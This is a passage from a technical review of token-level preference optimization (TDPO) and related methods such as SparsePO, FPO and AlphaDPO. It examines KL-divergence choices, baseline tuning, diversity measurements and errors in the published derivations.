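*The Choice of Divergence* (2025) supports forward KL. Models trained with a reverse KL term settled on one style of solution, while those trained with forward KL kept several. Reverse KL, or no KL at all, also reduced pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The paper attributes the difference to data as much as direction, because forward KL works like an "anchor dataset" that makes the model keep rehearsing what it already knew. TDPO's SeqKL has no such anchor, because the preference dataset supplies its contexts.

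*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes collapse to reverse KL when the model cannot match its target exactly. It suggests minimizing a forward KL towards a fixed target distribution over valid answers, which would reward covering all of them. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) notes that this requires samples from the target, which cannot be obtained in practice, and approximates the forward KL objective within groups of sampled answers. Both proposals use forward KL to pull the policy towards good answers, whereas a forward KL penalty pulls it towards the reference model, whether or not that model's answers are good.

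Others doubt that any choice of KL is enough. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) argues that reverse KL leads to the same exponentially reweighted policy as above and that large rewards can overwhelm forward KL. It demonstrates the effect on a network with only 24 parameters. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* traces the problem to maximizing average reward and calls weak regularization an incomplete explanation.

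The evidence on the strength of the KL penalty is clearer, and the effect depends on the starting model. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that diversity kept falling without a KL penalty. Adding one preserved some diversity but lowered training accuracy, a trade-off that was worthwhile only if the starting model was already capable. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) found both outcomes with one small model when it compared a KL penalty with a method that replays correct answers found earlier in training. The table gives the results at the strongest penalty, β = 0.3.

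| Task | Diversity score, KL penalty | Diversity score, replay | Pass@8, KL penalty | Pass@8, replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PantryPlan | 0.931 | 0.557 | 0.825 | 0.797 |
| MathIR | 0.099 | 0.039 | 0.207 | 0.816 |

On PantryPlan, the starting model already had a diversity score of 0.91, and staying close to it had no downside. On MathIR, the penalty preserved slightly more diversity than replay did but prevented the model from learning the task.

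The training data can reduce diversity even when the penalty stays the same. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) reports a drop in diversity when a model learns from its own predictions after seeing sampled demonstrations.

Another option is to replace the KL penalty with an entropy bonus of strength β. The ideal policy is then proportional to exp( r(y)/β ), so equally good answers become equally likely, however rare they were at first. But GX-Chen and colleagues point out that unequal rewards still produce exponential differences in probability. The formula also no longer includes the reference model, so only the reward discourages nonsense.

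### TDPO's forward KL difference

None of these studies tests the way TDPO uses forward KL. Their evidence for and against forward KL penalties does not apply to TDPO, because its forward KL term is the difference between the KL values of two responses, inside the margin.

The difference can affect entropy only through the gradient. In the film-review example, the policy gives "good", "fine" and "dull" probabilities of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, so its entropy is 0.61. The table shows the entropy after one gradient step of size 1 on the logits, ignoring β and the pair's weight.

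| Token in the data | DPO | TDPO1 | TDPO2 (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dull", in a rejected response | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| "good", in a chosen response | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.52 |

All the steps reduce entropy, but TDPO2 loses less entropy than DPO on the rejected token and the same amount on the chosen one. This is consistent with its higher entropy in the dialogue experiment. TDPO1 also loses less entropy than DPO on the rejected token, but it loses more on the chosen one, and the two differences cancel. The calculation therefore does not explain why TDPO1's entropy on the dialogues was almost as high as TDPO2's.

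## Comparisons by other teams on instruction-following benchmarks

The dialogue gains reported for TDPO come from its own developers' tests on a 2.8-billion-parameter model, where the DPO baseline may have been weak. Three later papers use TDPO as a baseline for their own methods, on newer and mostly larger models.

Zhu and colleagues report the most results. Their method, TGDPO, weights tokens by the rewards implied by an earlier DPO run. They took prompts from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, and had each model write five responses to every prompt. A reward model (PairRM or ArmoRM) ranked the five, and the best and worst became the chosen and rejected responses. In a fifth setting, they trained Llama3-8B-SFT-Mixture, a model with no earlier preference training, on UltraFeedback's own responses, which other models had written.

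GPT-4o then judged the trained models' answers on AlpacaEval 2 and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins against a fixed version of GPT-4. The team also reports a win rate against GPT-4 on MT-Bench.

The other two papers mainly report average scores on tests with checkable answers, such as multiple-choice questions and school mathematics. *Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) weights tokens by their estimated influence on the model's prediction and adds a loss that pulls generated text towards the chosen response. Nguyen and colleagues propose TBPO, which applies the preference model at every token position.

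| Team | Model | Preference data | Metric | DPO | TDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Llama3-8B-Instruct | Own responses, PairRM | AlpacaEval 2 / Arena-Hard / MT-Bench win rate (%) | 41.7 / 30.4 / 37.5 | 40.7 / 30.2 / 39.0 |
| | Llama3-8B-Instruct | Own responses, ArmoRM | Same | 40.8 / 36.2 / 46.3 | 41.3 / 36.7 / 42.5 |
| | Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | Own responses, ArmoRM | Same | 29.6 / 23.2 / 29.4 | 30.3 / 23.1 / 30.0 |
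| | Gemma2-2B-it | Own responses, ArmoRM | Same | 40.8 / 26.4 / 43.1 | 41.5 / 27.0 / 40.0 |
| | Llama3-8B-SFT-Mixture | UltraFeedback | Same | 9.9 / 10.2 / 19.5 | 11.0 / 11.7 / 15.7 |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | Not named | Average of six tests | 61.5 | 61.2 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | Not named | Same | 66.8 | 65.8 |
| | Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Not named | Same | 44.8 | 43.9 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Mistral 7B v0.1 | UltraFeedback Binarized | Average of six tests | 59.30 | 58.41 |
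| | Llama 3 8B | Llama3-UltraFeedback-ArmoRM | Same | 66.24 | 67.91 |

If we use the AlpacaEval 2 result for each of Zhu and colleagues' settings, TDPO beats DPO in five of the ten rows and loses in the other five.

### Near-ties on judged answers

Zhu and colleagues call TDPO's performance "very close" to DPO's. On average across their five settings, TDPO scores 0.4 points higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2, 0.5 higher on Arena-Hard, and 1.7 lower on MT-Bench. On MT-Bench's separate 1-to-10 rating, TDPO ties with DPO in two settings and scores 0.1 to 0.3 lower in the other three.

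Differences of this size could easily be chance. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, so the standard error is about 1.7 points for a win rate near 40%. On Arena-Hard, it is about 2 points for a win rate near 30%. On MT-Bench, TDPO's deficit of 3.8 points on Llama3-8B-Instruct with ArmoRM labels is six judgments out of 160. The benchmarks can detect larger effects, such as TGDPO's 6.2-point lead over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 with Llama3.2-3B.

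Response length may also matter, because judges tend to favour longer answers. AlpacaEval 2 has a length-controlled win rate, which estimates the result if both answers were equally long. In Zhao and colleagues' results for Llama3-8B-Instruct with ArmoRM labels, DPO has a higher ordinary win rate than SimPO, which uses no reference model (40.8% against 37.0%), but a lower length-controlled win rate (38.2% against 41.2%). Zhu and colleagues give neither length-controlled win rates nor response lengths for TDPO, so a lead of half a point could come from slightly longer answers.

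### A KL weight of 0.01

The near-ties may have a simpler cause in the settings used for TDPO. Zhu and colleagues ran a grid search for DPO, SimPO and TGDPO, but for TDPO they reused the settings they had found for DPO and added a "KL-penalty scale of 0.01". They print the loss of TDPO1, which has no such scale, so the 0.01 is probably the α of TDPO2, which defaults to 0.5, fifty times as high.

With α = 0.01, TDPO2 is almost the same method as DPO. For the example pair in the gradient analysis, the default α adds 28% to the pair's weight, while an α of 0.01 adds only 0.5%. On this reading, the experiment hardly tests the KL terms. It is more useful as a measure of noise, since the scores from two nearly identical losses differed by as much as 1.5 points on Arena-Hard and 3.8 on MT-Bench.

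The scale could also replace the product αβ and multiply the SeqKL difference directly. The effective α would then be 1 in the two Llama3-8B-Instruct settings, where β was 0.01, and 0.1 in the other three, where β was 0.1, so only the Llama3-8B-Instruct settings would have had a strong KL correction. In one of those two settings, TDPO scored lower than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, and in the other it scored higher, by a point or less each time.

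### Why a gain on Pythia might not carry over

Even with a larger α, TDPO might have had less to correct in these experiments than in the dialogue experiment on Pythia-2.8B, partly because DPO was better tuned. On Llama3-8B-Instruct with PairRM labels, Zhu and colleagues tried two values of β for DPO.

| DPO setting | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1 | 34.8% | 26.7% |
| β = 0.01 | 41.7% | 30.4% |

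Changing β raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 6.9 points, more than six times the largest difference between DPO and TDPO on that benchmark. A team that compared TDPO with DPO only at β = 0.1 could mistake the effect of a poorly chosen β for a weakness of DPO's loss.

A small β also weakens the KL terms' effect on how much weight each pair gets. With β = 0.1, TDPO1 gives the worked pair 58% more weight than DPO. With β = 0.01 and the same log-ratios and SeqKLs, the margins are 0.03 for TDPO1 and 0.10 for DPO, both weights are close to 0.5, and the difference shrinks to 4%. The KL terms still change the direction of the update, but they give little extra weight to pairs with unequal divergence. Zhu and colleagues' loss curves suggest this happened in practice, because DPO's loss barely fell under its best settings.

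Zhu and colleagues also used low learning rates, between a tenth and a seventh of the default that Zeng and colleagues list. DPO has less opportunity to drift at a lower learning rate. TDPO's added terms are meant to limit drift, so they should help most when training goes on too long. When Zhu and colleagues trained DPO until its loss converged, its win rate fell from 41.7% to 30.7% on AlpacaEval 2, almost exactly the starting model's rate, and to 17.9% on Arena-Hard, below the starting model's 21.4%. They did not train TDPO to convergence, which would have been a much better test of whether the KL terms prevent damage from excessive divergence.

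The source of the responses is another possible explanation. In four of the settings, the model wrote both responses itself, so even the rejected ones were fairly likely under the reference model. The squeezing effect, in which DPO shifts probability to tokens that are already likely, is generally weaker when the rejected responses are likely. Other models wrote the HH dialogues, so a penalty on rejected responses may have been more useful there. The fifth setting, which also used responses from other models, partly fits this explanation. TDPO has its largest leads there on AlpacaEval 2 (1.1 points) and Arena-Hard (1.5 points), but its MT-Bench deficit also ties its largest. Nguyen and colleagues trained both of their models on responses from other models too, and TDPO beat DPO on one and lost on the other.

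### Tests with checkable answers

Yang and colleagues use a TDPO KL weight (α) of 0.5 and a β of 0.1, as Zeng and colleagues did, so the objection about a tiny α does not apply to this comparison. Averaged over three models, TDPO scores 57.0, DPO 57.7 and supervised fine-tuning alone 56.7. TDPO scores lower than DPO on all six tests, with gaps ranging from 0.3 points on general knowledge (MMLU) to 1.5 on following exact instructions (IFEval). On Mistral-7B, TDPO also scores slightly lower than supervised fine-tuning.

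These gaps are small relative to the precision of the data. Almost every score in the per-model results is a whole or half number, which suggests rounding. HumanEval, the programming test, has 164 problems, so the one-point gap between DPO and TDPO on Llama-3.1-8B amounts to fewer than two problems. The results show no advantage for TDPO, but they are too coarse to establish that it is worse.

Nguyen and colleagues found larger differences, in opposite directions on their two models.

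| Test | Mistral 7B: TDPO minus DPO | Llama 3 8B: TDPO minus DPO |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | +0.31 | +2.06 |
| ARC (school science) | +2.14 | +2.99 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | −1.98 | +0.16 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | +1.18 | +3.29 |
| Winogrande (pronoun reference) | −0.79 | +0.71 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | −6.22 | +0.90 |

On Mistral, TDPO's whole deficit comes from the mathematics test, GSM8K, without which it would lead by an average of 0.2 points. The GSM8K gap is about 3.6 times its standard error, so the choice of test questions is unlikely to explain it. On Llama 3, TDPO leads on every test, but only its HellaSwag lead is well outside the standard error. The standard errors reflect only the choice of questions, and the team describes no repeated training runs, so a different random seed might change either result.

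Both baselines used β = 0.1 here, and TDPO's other settings came from its paper and official code. DPO did much better with β = 0.01 in one of Zhu and colleagues' settings, so TDPO's lead on Llama 3 may partly reflect an untuned DPO. The same could be true of TDPO on Mistral.

A model can become more helpful without learning any science or mathematics, and the averages mix reasoning, factual knowledge and resistance to false beliefs, so these tests don't quite measure what preference training is meant to improve. They are more useful for detecting damage to a model's existing abilities, which makes the drop in mathematics on Mistral the most informative single figure.

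### Judged quality and diversity in the TBPO experiments

Nguyen and colleagues also used language models to judge open-ended answers, and these results slightly favour TDPO over DPO. On MT-Bench, they compared one version of TBPO with each baseline. It won less often against TDPO (66% of comparisons according to Llama 3 70B and 68% according to a Mistral model) than against DPO (73% and 77%). The team did not report a direct comparison between DPO and TDPO. Each win rate comes from 160 judgments and has a standard error of about 3.5 points.

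On 200 prompts from the HH dataset, the judges compared each model's answer with the one that people had preferred.

| Judge | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | TDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.5% | 87.5% | 90.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 91.5% | 86.2% | 90.3% |

TDPO beats DPO by three to four points, or six to eight prompts. But the judges disagree about whether either method improves on fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone, and the reference answers are so easy to beat that the models' scores can't differ much.

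The same paper is the only one of the three that measures TDPO's diversity. The team drew five responses to each of 100 UltraFeedback prompts and calculated predictive entropy, Self-BLEU and Distinct-1, the share of distinct words in the responses. They group TDPO with DPO because both had lower entropy and more overlap between responses than the model fine-tuned on chosen responses. In the HH experiment, by contrast, TDPO2's entropy was far higher than DPO's. The UltraFeedback result suggests that such a wide gap is not typical of TDPO.

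The new measurement weakens the diversity claim but does not settle it. Nguyen and colleagues were promoting a method they describe as more diverse, and they show the results only as a plot. Their fine-tuned model had an extra round of training, so it is not the reference model that DPO and TDPO started from, and how much variety either method lost is still unknown. The low learning rate, a tenth of Zeng and colleagues' default, may also have kept DPO from losing as much variety as it did on the HH dialogues.

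Yang and colleagues also measured diversity, but only for DPO, one other baseline and their own method. Leaving out TDPO is surprising, because two of them, Ning Yang and Guoqing Liu, co-wrote the TDPO paper. Zhu and colleagues report neither diversity nor divergence from the reference model for any method. If a version of TDPO gave equally good answers with more variety or less divergence, their results would not show that advantage.

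### Baselines in papers about other methods

A team has more reason to tune the method it proposes than the methods it compares against. Zhu and colleagues chose TGDPO's main coefficient separately for each setting, with values from 0.2 to 2.0, but used a single KL scale for TDPO throughout. This kind of imbalance mainly exaggerates the new method's lead. It should affect the ranking of DPO and TDPO less, since the team is promoting neither.

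Other teams tend to run TDPO with settings chosen for DPO, which gives DPO an advantage. TDPO's KL terms usually lower the margin, so the β and learning rate that work best for DPO may not be best for TDPO. Zeng and colleagues' own comparison may instead favor TDPO. A fair test would give both methods the same tuning budget, including a search over α for TDPO.

Repeated figures can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Zhao and colleagues compared Se-DPO, which lets β vary by token, with four baselines from Zhu and colleagues' settings, including DPO but not TDPO. All 64 figures in their main results for the starting models, DPO, SimPO and TGDPO match those in Zhu and colleagues' paper to the last digit. New training runs and newly sampled answers would almost certainly have changed some of them, so the figures appear to be reused. This is common and saves computing time, but DPO's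 41.7% in the second paper is not a replication of the first result.

When quality is equal, DPO's shorter training time is a further advantage. On the same four H100 processors, Nguyen and colleagues needed 1 hour 52 minutes for DPO and 2 hours 29 minutes for TDPO, a third longer. The KL terms take little computation, so memory is a likely cause. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and the full next-token distributions for one response of 2,048 tokens take up about a gigabyte at 32-bit precision. TDPO has to hold and compare these distributions from both the policy and the reference model. A developer could complete four DPO runs in the time three TDPO runs take, and use the extra run to try another β.

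## Experiments that mask, replace or approximate the KL term

TDPO holds and compares two full next-token distributions at every position, so training it takes more memory and compute than training DPO. Three other methods keep TDPO's general design but avoid part of that comparison. SparsePO gives each position a weight, which can be zero. FPO compares a small set of internal features instead of the whole vocabulary, and AlphaDPO uses only the probabilities of the two responses. If these substitutes work as well as TDPO, computing the KL over the full vocabulary at every position is probably unnecessary, as long as nothing else in the methods explains their results.

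### Weights for each token

SparsePO rests on the idea that a few words often decide a preference, such as an insult in an otherwise polite answer. Christopoulou and colleagues therefore want to hold only the important tokens close to the reference model and leave the rest free, which they expect to make responses more varied. They multiply the KL penalty in TDPO's next-token objective by a mask m(s), a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the prefix s. The best policy becomes

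π(z|s) = π_ref(z|s) · exp( Q_ref(s, z) / (β · m(s)) ) / Z(s).

The mask works like a β that varies with the prefix. It does not depend on the next token, so the partition functions cancel as they do in TDPO. In the resulting loss, the mask multiplies both the log-ratio and the KL at each position.

This gives the mask two conflicting roles. In the objective, a mask near zero lets the policy move further from the reference model. In the two-token example with β = 1, a mask of 0.1 after the token *a* would make the ideal policy choose *a* again almost every time, instead of 88% of the time. In the loss, however, the same mask nearly removes that position from the margin, so training does little to change the policy there directly.

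Christopoulou and colleagues obtain the masks in two ways. MaPO averages the frozen reference model's internal activations at each token and standardizes these averages over the response. Standardized values average zero, so many weights would be negative unless the code clips them, and the paper's description does not mention clipping. SparsePO learns the mask during training, using a small network that takes the reference model's hidden states as input. The network ends in a ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero, so some tokens get zero weight. The log-ratio and the KL can share one mask or have independent masks, although the derivation supports only a shared one.

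A learned mask may not select the tokens that need a constraint. KL divergence is never negative, so giving it more weight always lowers the loss on one of the two responses and raises it on the other. Training can therefore reduce the loss by changing the KL mask without improving the policy. Christopoulou and colleagues limit this by using one network for both responses and penalizing large mask parameters.

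### A KL term with the opposite sign

The printed SparsePO loss is −E log σ(u − δ), with

u = β · ( Σ m_u · log-ratio over the tokens of y_w − Σ m_u · log-ratio over the tokens of y_l ),

δ = β · ( Σ m_d · KL(π_θ || π_ref) over the positions of y_w − Σ m_d · KL(π_θ || π_ref) over the positions of y_l ).

Here m_u masks the log-ratios and m_d masks the KL terms. The KL terms have the opposite signs and the opposite direction to those in TDPO1.

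The difference arises in the appendix, where the derivation turns Q_ref into an advantage by subtracting the average of β · m · log(π/π_ref) under the reference model. That average equals −β · m · KL(π_ref || π), so subtracting it should add the forward KL term β · m · KL(π_ref || π). Christopoulou and colleagues instead write this term as −β · m · KL(π || π_ref).

A single mistake, taking the average under the new policy, would produce both changes. But V_ref is an average under the reference model, so SparsePO's printed formula predicts the wrong preferences. For the ideal policy π_tok in the two-token example, TDPO1's formula gives the correct 73.1% for *aa* over *ba*, and the log-ratios alone give 63.8%. SparsePO's printed formula, with every mask set to 1, gives 55.9%, so its KL term moves the prediction away from the correct value.

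The printed SparsePO loss also has the opposite effect on the gradient to TDPO's loss and would make squeezing worse. In the film-review example with "dull" in a rejected response, one unit step under the SparsePO loss increases the logit lead of "good" over "fine" by 1.0, compared with 0.65 under DPO and 0.2 under TDPO1.

If the error in Christopoulou and colleagues' printed loss is only in the paper, their experiments test a masked version of TDPO1. If their code contains the same error, any success in those experiments would count against TDPO's reasoning.

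### How sparsity changes with β

Sparsity is the share of tokens whose mask is zero. On the film reviews, with independent masks, the reward mask started at about 80% sparsity, rose slightly and then fell, to as low as 20% by the end of training. Larger values of β slowed this fall up to β = 0.8, beyond which the trend reversed. The KL mask was sparser at larger values of β, and its sparsity stayed below 20% when β was small enough.

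At low β, the masks remove most of the log-ratios but keep most of the KLs, and the KL term dominates the loss. At high β, both masks are so sparse that the model learns little. Values between 0.6 and 4 gave intermediate sparsity.

Christopoulou and colleagues observed lower divergence at high β and suggest that a sparser KL mask lets fewer tokens diverge. This is hard to reconcile with their own objective, where a zero in the mask removes a token's KL penalty and leaves it free to diverge. A simpler explanation is that the policy barely moved because it had lost so much of its training signal.

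The best sparsity also depended on the task. It was 60–80% for helpful and harmless dialogue but 20–40% for summaries and programs, where few tokens can be ignored. On programs, the KL masks were sparser than the reward masks, perhaps because variable names are flexible but the syntax around them must be exact.

### SparsePO's results against TDPO

For dialogue, Christopoulou and colleagues trained Pythia-1.4B on the HH dataset. In the 2024 version of the paper, they tested its reasoning, knowledge and instruction following, not its helpfulness. The average below covers seven scores on a scale of 0 to 100, two of them from IFEval.

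| Method | Average | IFEval prompts fully followed |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 7.22 | 14.97% |
| DPO | 5.74 | 10.54% |
| TDPO1 | 5.71 | 9.98% |
| TDPO2 | 5.32 | 8.32% |
| MaPO | 6.45 | 12.57% |
| SparsePO, shared mask | 6.65 | 12.38% |
| SparsePO, independent masks | 6.25 | 11.28% |

The masked methods score higher than both versions of TDPO, but the fine-tuned model, which had no preference training, scores higher than all of them. A method that changed the model less would therefore score higher here even if it learned fewer of the preferences. SparsePO was trained at half the baselines' learning rate, which may have raised its score in this way. MaPO apparently used the same rate as the baselines, so the learning rate is unlikely to fully explain the masked methods' lead over TDPO.

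The scores are also very low, and about two thirds of the shared mask's lead over TDPO1 comes from IFEval. When IFEval is scored by whole prompts, that lead is 13 prompts out of 541.

An ablation on a smaller model, Pythia-410M, raises more doubt about the learned masks. A learned mask averaged 8.14, a mask of random numbers between 0 and 1 averaged 7.51, and a learned mask restricted to zeros and ones averaged 7.01. The random mask beat the ordinary learned one on four of the five tests other than IFEval. Changing the penalty on the mask's parameters moved the average between 7.46 and 8.14, about as much as switching from the learned mask to the random one. The ablation has no run with every mask set to 1, which would have shown whether masking helps at all.

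The summarization experiment comes closer to a proper test of quality against diversity, because it compares the methods at four sampling temperatures. Christopoulou and colleagues trained GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on 40,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts and sampled five summaries for each of 120 posts. At similar Self-BLEU, SparsePO's summaries were closer to the reference summaries than those of DPO or TDPO. SparsePO did worse on EDNA, which combines diversity with faithfulness to the post, and at temperature 1.0 the methods were about equal. SparsePO used β = 0.1 and the others 0.5, so the results may reflect β as well as the masks. Christopoulou and colleagues do not describe any advantage of TDPO over DPO, although the diversity benefit claimed for TDPO should appear in this experiment.

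For programming, they trained StarCoder-1B on pairs of solutions to 183 Python problems, in which the chosen program passed its tests and the rejected one failed. They tuned β separately for each method, which makes the comparison between DPO and TDPO unusually fair. However, they tuned it on HumanEval, one of the two benchmarks they report.

| Method | HumanEval pass@1 | HumanEval pass@100 | MBPP pass@1 | MBPP pass@100 |
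|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.61 | 46.34 | 21.36 | 62.40 |
| TDPO1 | 14.46 | 46.34 | 21.58 | 61.60 |
| TDPO2 | 13.30 | 45.73 | 19.93 | 62.00 |
| SparsePO, shared mask | 14.15 | 42.68 | 20.92 | 64.80 |
| SparsePO, independent masks | 14.39 | 44.51 | 19.81 | 62.00 |

TDPO2 scores below DPO in every column and on pass@10. Pass@100 depends partly on how varied the attempts are, so TDPO2's lower score there shows no benefit from diversity either. With 100 attempts per problem, the shared mask solves 12 more of the 500 MBPP problems than DPO, but 6 fewer of the 164 HumanEval problems. Christopoulou and colleagues suggest that no small set of tokens makes a program correct.

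In the abstract of the version published in late 2025, Christopoulou and colleagues report win-rate gains of 10 points for summaries and 3 points for dialogue, and they no longer list code generation among the tasks. Win rates measure preference learning more directly than the leaderboard scores do, but the researchers do not state in the abstract which opponent they used to calculate them.

### Features in place of the vocabulary

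Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Constrain Alignment with Sparse Autoencoders*, try instead to reduce the computing resources the KL term requires. Their method, FPO (feature-level constrained preference optimization), compares the two models' internal states using a sparse autoencoder. This small network converts a model's hidden state, the vector the model computes at each token, into a much longer list of features. It is trained to reconstruct the hidden state from the list while using few features at once. Of about 16,000 features, fewer than 50 are typically active to any significant degree, and researchers can often match a feature to a recognizable topic or pattern.

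FPO takes TDPO2's loss and replaces each SeqKL with

D(x, y) = (1/k) · Σ ( c_θ,i − c_ref,i )²,

where c_θ,i is the activation of feature i in the policy, pooled over all tokens of the response, and c_ref,i is the same for the reference model. The sum covers only the most active features of the two models. FPO keeps TDPO2's stop-gradient on the chosen response and its default α of 0.5. It also divides each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens, a step known as length normalization that DPO and TDPO do not have.

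To justify the replacement, Yin and colleagues prove that a small squared difference between features implies a small KL at that position, assuming that the autoencoder reconstructs the hidden state accurately and that the logits have changed little. The result does not carry over to the loss, because FPO pools the features before comparing them. If a feature rises by 1 at one token and falls by 1 at another, the pooled difference is zero and the policy receives no penalty, although its predictions may have changed a lot at both tokens.

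Some empirical evidence supports using FPO's feature gap in place of the SeqKL gap. Across 32 sets of responses, the methods that ended with a small SeqKL gap between chosen and rejected responses also had a small feature gap. This suggests that the two measures agree on these models, but strong optimization with FPO might change the policy in ways that only the KL would detect.

### What the memory saving consists of

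Gemma 2, the model family in these experiments, has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so a response of 1,024 tokens requires about 262 million probabilities. That is more than a tenth of the number of weights in a 2-billion-parameter model. For each response, TDPO needs a set of this size from both the policy and the reference model, and it needs the policy's set again later to calculate the gradient.

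FPO also saves memory by caching. The reference model never changes, so a developer can run it once, save the values the loss needs and unload it. DPO needs two saved numbers per pair, while FPO needs one number per pair and a short list of features for each response. For 10,000 pairs with 50 features per response, FPO's cache takes about 4 megabytes. Saving TDPO's reference distributions for 10,000 pairs of 1,024-token responses would take about 21 terabytes, so in practice TDPO has to keep the reference model loaded.

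Yin and colleagues found that FPO used 17.6% less memory than TDPO2 on one H100 processor. Part of this reduction comes from avoiding the KL and part from unloading the reference model, which DPO can also do without an autoencoder. FPO still needs a pass through the reference model beforehand, so it reduces peak memory more than total computation. It also needs an autoencoder trained for the model in question, which Gemma 2 has and many other models do not. A developer could instead save only the reference model's most likely tokens at each position and compute an approximate KL from them, but Yin and colleagues did not try this.

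### FPO's quality and diversity

Yin and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B on general conversations, then trained them on UltraFeedback. GPT-4 Turbo compared FPO's answers with those of every other method, so a 50% win rate means a tie.

| FPO's win rate against | 2B: AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled / ordinary | 2B: Arena-Hard | 9B: AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled / ordinary | 9B: Arena-Hard |
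|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.7 / 55.1 | 53.2 | 51.2 / 52.4 | 53.4 |
| DPO | 51.7 / 50.8 | 51.6 | 51.0 / 51.0 | 51.2 |
| TDPO1 | 51.5 / 54.4 | 51.4 | 50.8 / 50.2 | 51.8 |
| TDPO2 | 50.9 / 54.0 | 50.6 | 50.2 / 49.9 | 49.5 |
| SimPO | 51.1 / 52.2 | 51.4 | 50.2 / 51.8 | 51.0 |

Yin and colleagues claim an improvement of more than five points, which refers to FPO's 55.1% win rate against the fine-tuned model. Against TDPO2, FPO is clearly ahead only on the smaller model's ordinary win rate, and most of that lead disappears with length control. In a later comparison on the same model, apparently also against TDPO2, FPO scores 50.2% and 51.8%. The standard error is about 1.8 points, so FPO and TDPO2 are roughly equal.

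However, none of these methods improved much on the fine-tuned model. When preference training has such a small effect, one would expect its variants to perform about the same whether or not the KL term matters.

The same experiments give another independent measurement of TDPO's diversity. Accuracy again refers to the ranking of each pair, and entropy is measured on answers generated for AlpacaEval 2 prompts.

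| Method | Accuracy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 59.9% | 1.66 |
| TDPO1 | 63.2% | 1.65 |
| TDPO2 | 64.2% | 1.68 |
| SimPO | 63.4% | 1.64 |
| SimPO with a KL term | 63.6% | 1.66 |
| FPO | 64.1% | 1.68 |

In Zeng and colleagues' dialogue experiment, TDPO2's entropy was 54% higher than DPO's. Here it is 1% higher, and TDPO1's is slightly lower than DPO's. TDPO2 again improves accuracy over DPO, by 4.3 points, but SimPO achieves most of that gain without a KL term or a reference model. DPO was run with β = 0.1 without a search over other values, so part of the gain may again reflect an untuned baseline.

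In the ablations, a larger α held the features more tightly but reduced alignment, and the stop-gradient helped, as in TDPO2. An autoencoder near the model's output worked better than one in an earlier layer. Using several layers at once reduced accuracy from 64.1% with layer 25 alone to 58.2% with layers 24 and 25, and to 51.4%, almost chance, with layers 0, 12 and 25. FPO beat the other methods at three or four of five sampling temperatures, but each comparison used only 100 questions.

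The most important question for the KL term is whether FPO needs its feature penalty. Without it, FPO would be DPO with length normalization, and Yin and colleagues give no win rate for that method. The closest available comparisons are SimPO and a version of SimPO with a KL term. Against the same opponent, SimPO had a length-controlled win rate of 49.8%, SimPO with the KL term had 50.6%, and FPO had 50.2%. On this benchmark, the differences between using no penalty, a KL penalty and a feature penalty are within the margin of error.

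Unlike a KL over next tokens, a penalty on features lets a developer choose which ones to constrain, which may be a separate advantage. When Yin and colleagues applied the penalty to features linked to French, the share of French output fell from 80% to 3%, while German and Italian remained at 45% and 50%. Penalizing changes in safety-related features raised the success rate of attacks on the model from 30% to 80%. A plausible explanation is that the penalty kept the model from learning the behaviour in question, but confirming this would require the reference model's own rates.

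### Testing AlphaDPO's approximation

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaDPO*, remove even the features. Their loss starts from SimPO, which scores a response by its average log-probability per token and asks the chosen response to lead by a fixed target γ. AlphaDPO makes the target vary from pair to pair:

L_AlphaDPO = −E log σ( u − sg( γ + α · M* ) ),

where u is SimPO's score difference. M is simply DPO's margin. M* is M after subtracting its mean over the data and dividing by its standard deviation. The coefficient α is between 0.05 and 0.2 in their final settings and is unrelated to TDPO2's α.

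Lemma 4.1 connects M to TDPO. It states that M approximates TDPO1's correction δ, which is the rejected response's SeqKL minus the chosen response's, multiplied by β. The argument replaces each SeqKL with the response's negative log-ratio. Because forward KL is an average under the reference model, this replacement holds on average only for responses sampled from that model, before annotators have sorted them into chosen and rejected.

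In the two-token example, the negative log-ratio under π_tok, averaged over the reference model's responses, is 0.217, exactly the average SeqKL. The match fails for the pair *aa* and *ab*. Both responses pass through the same prefixes, so they have the same SeqKL and δ is zero. But M is 2 when *aa* is the chosen response and −2 when *ab* is. Annotators prefer *aa* 88% of the time, so M averages 1.52 for this pair.

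A log-ratio can also give a negative KL estimate for a single response, which is impossible for a true KL divergence. In the pair from the gradient analysis, the chosen response has a log-ratio of +2 and a SeqKL of 5, so its KL estimate under the lemma would be −2. The estimate is negative whenever training makes a chosen response more likely, as it is supposed to do.

The approximation would also make TDPO pointless. TDPO1's margin is M − δ, where M is DPO's margin. If δ equalled M, TDPO1's margin would be zero for every pair and the model would learn nothing. The lemma's error is M − δ, which TDPO1 trains the policy to increase, so the approximation gets worse as training succeeds.

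The proof in the appendix also has problems. Wu and colleagues replace the average under the reference model with a uniform average over the vocabulary, arguing that the reference model may be poor, but this average is not the log-ratio of the tokens that occur. They then drop a minus sign, arrive at −M, and rewrite it as M.

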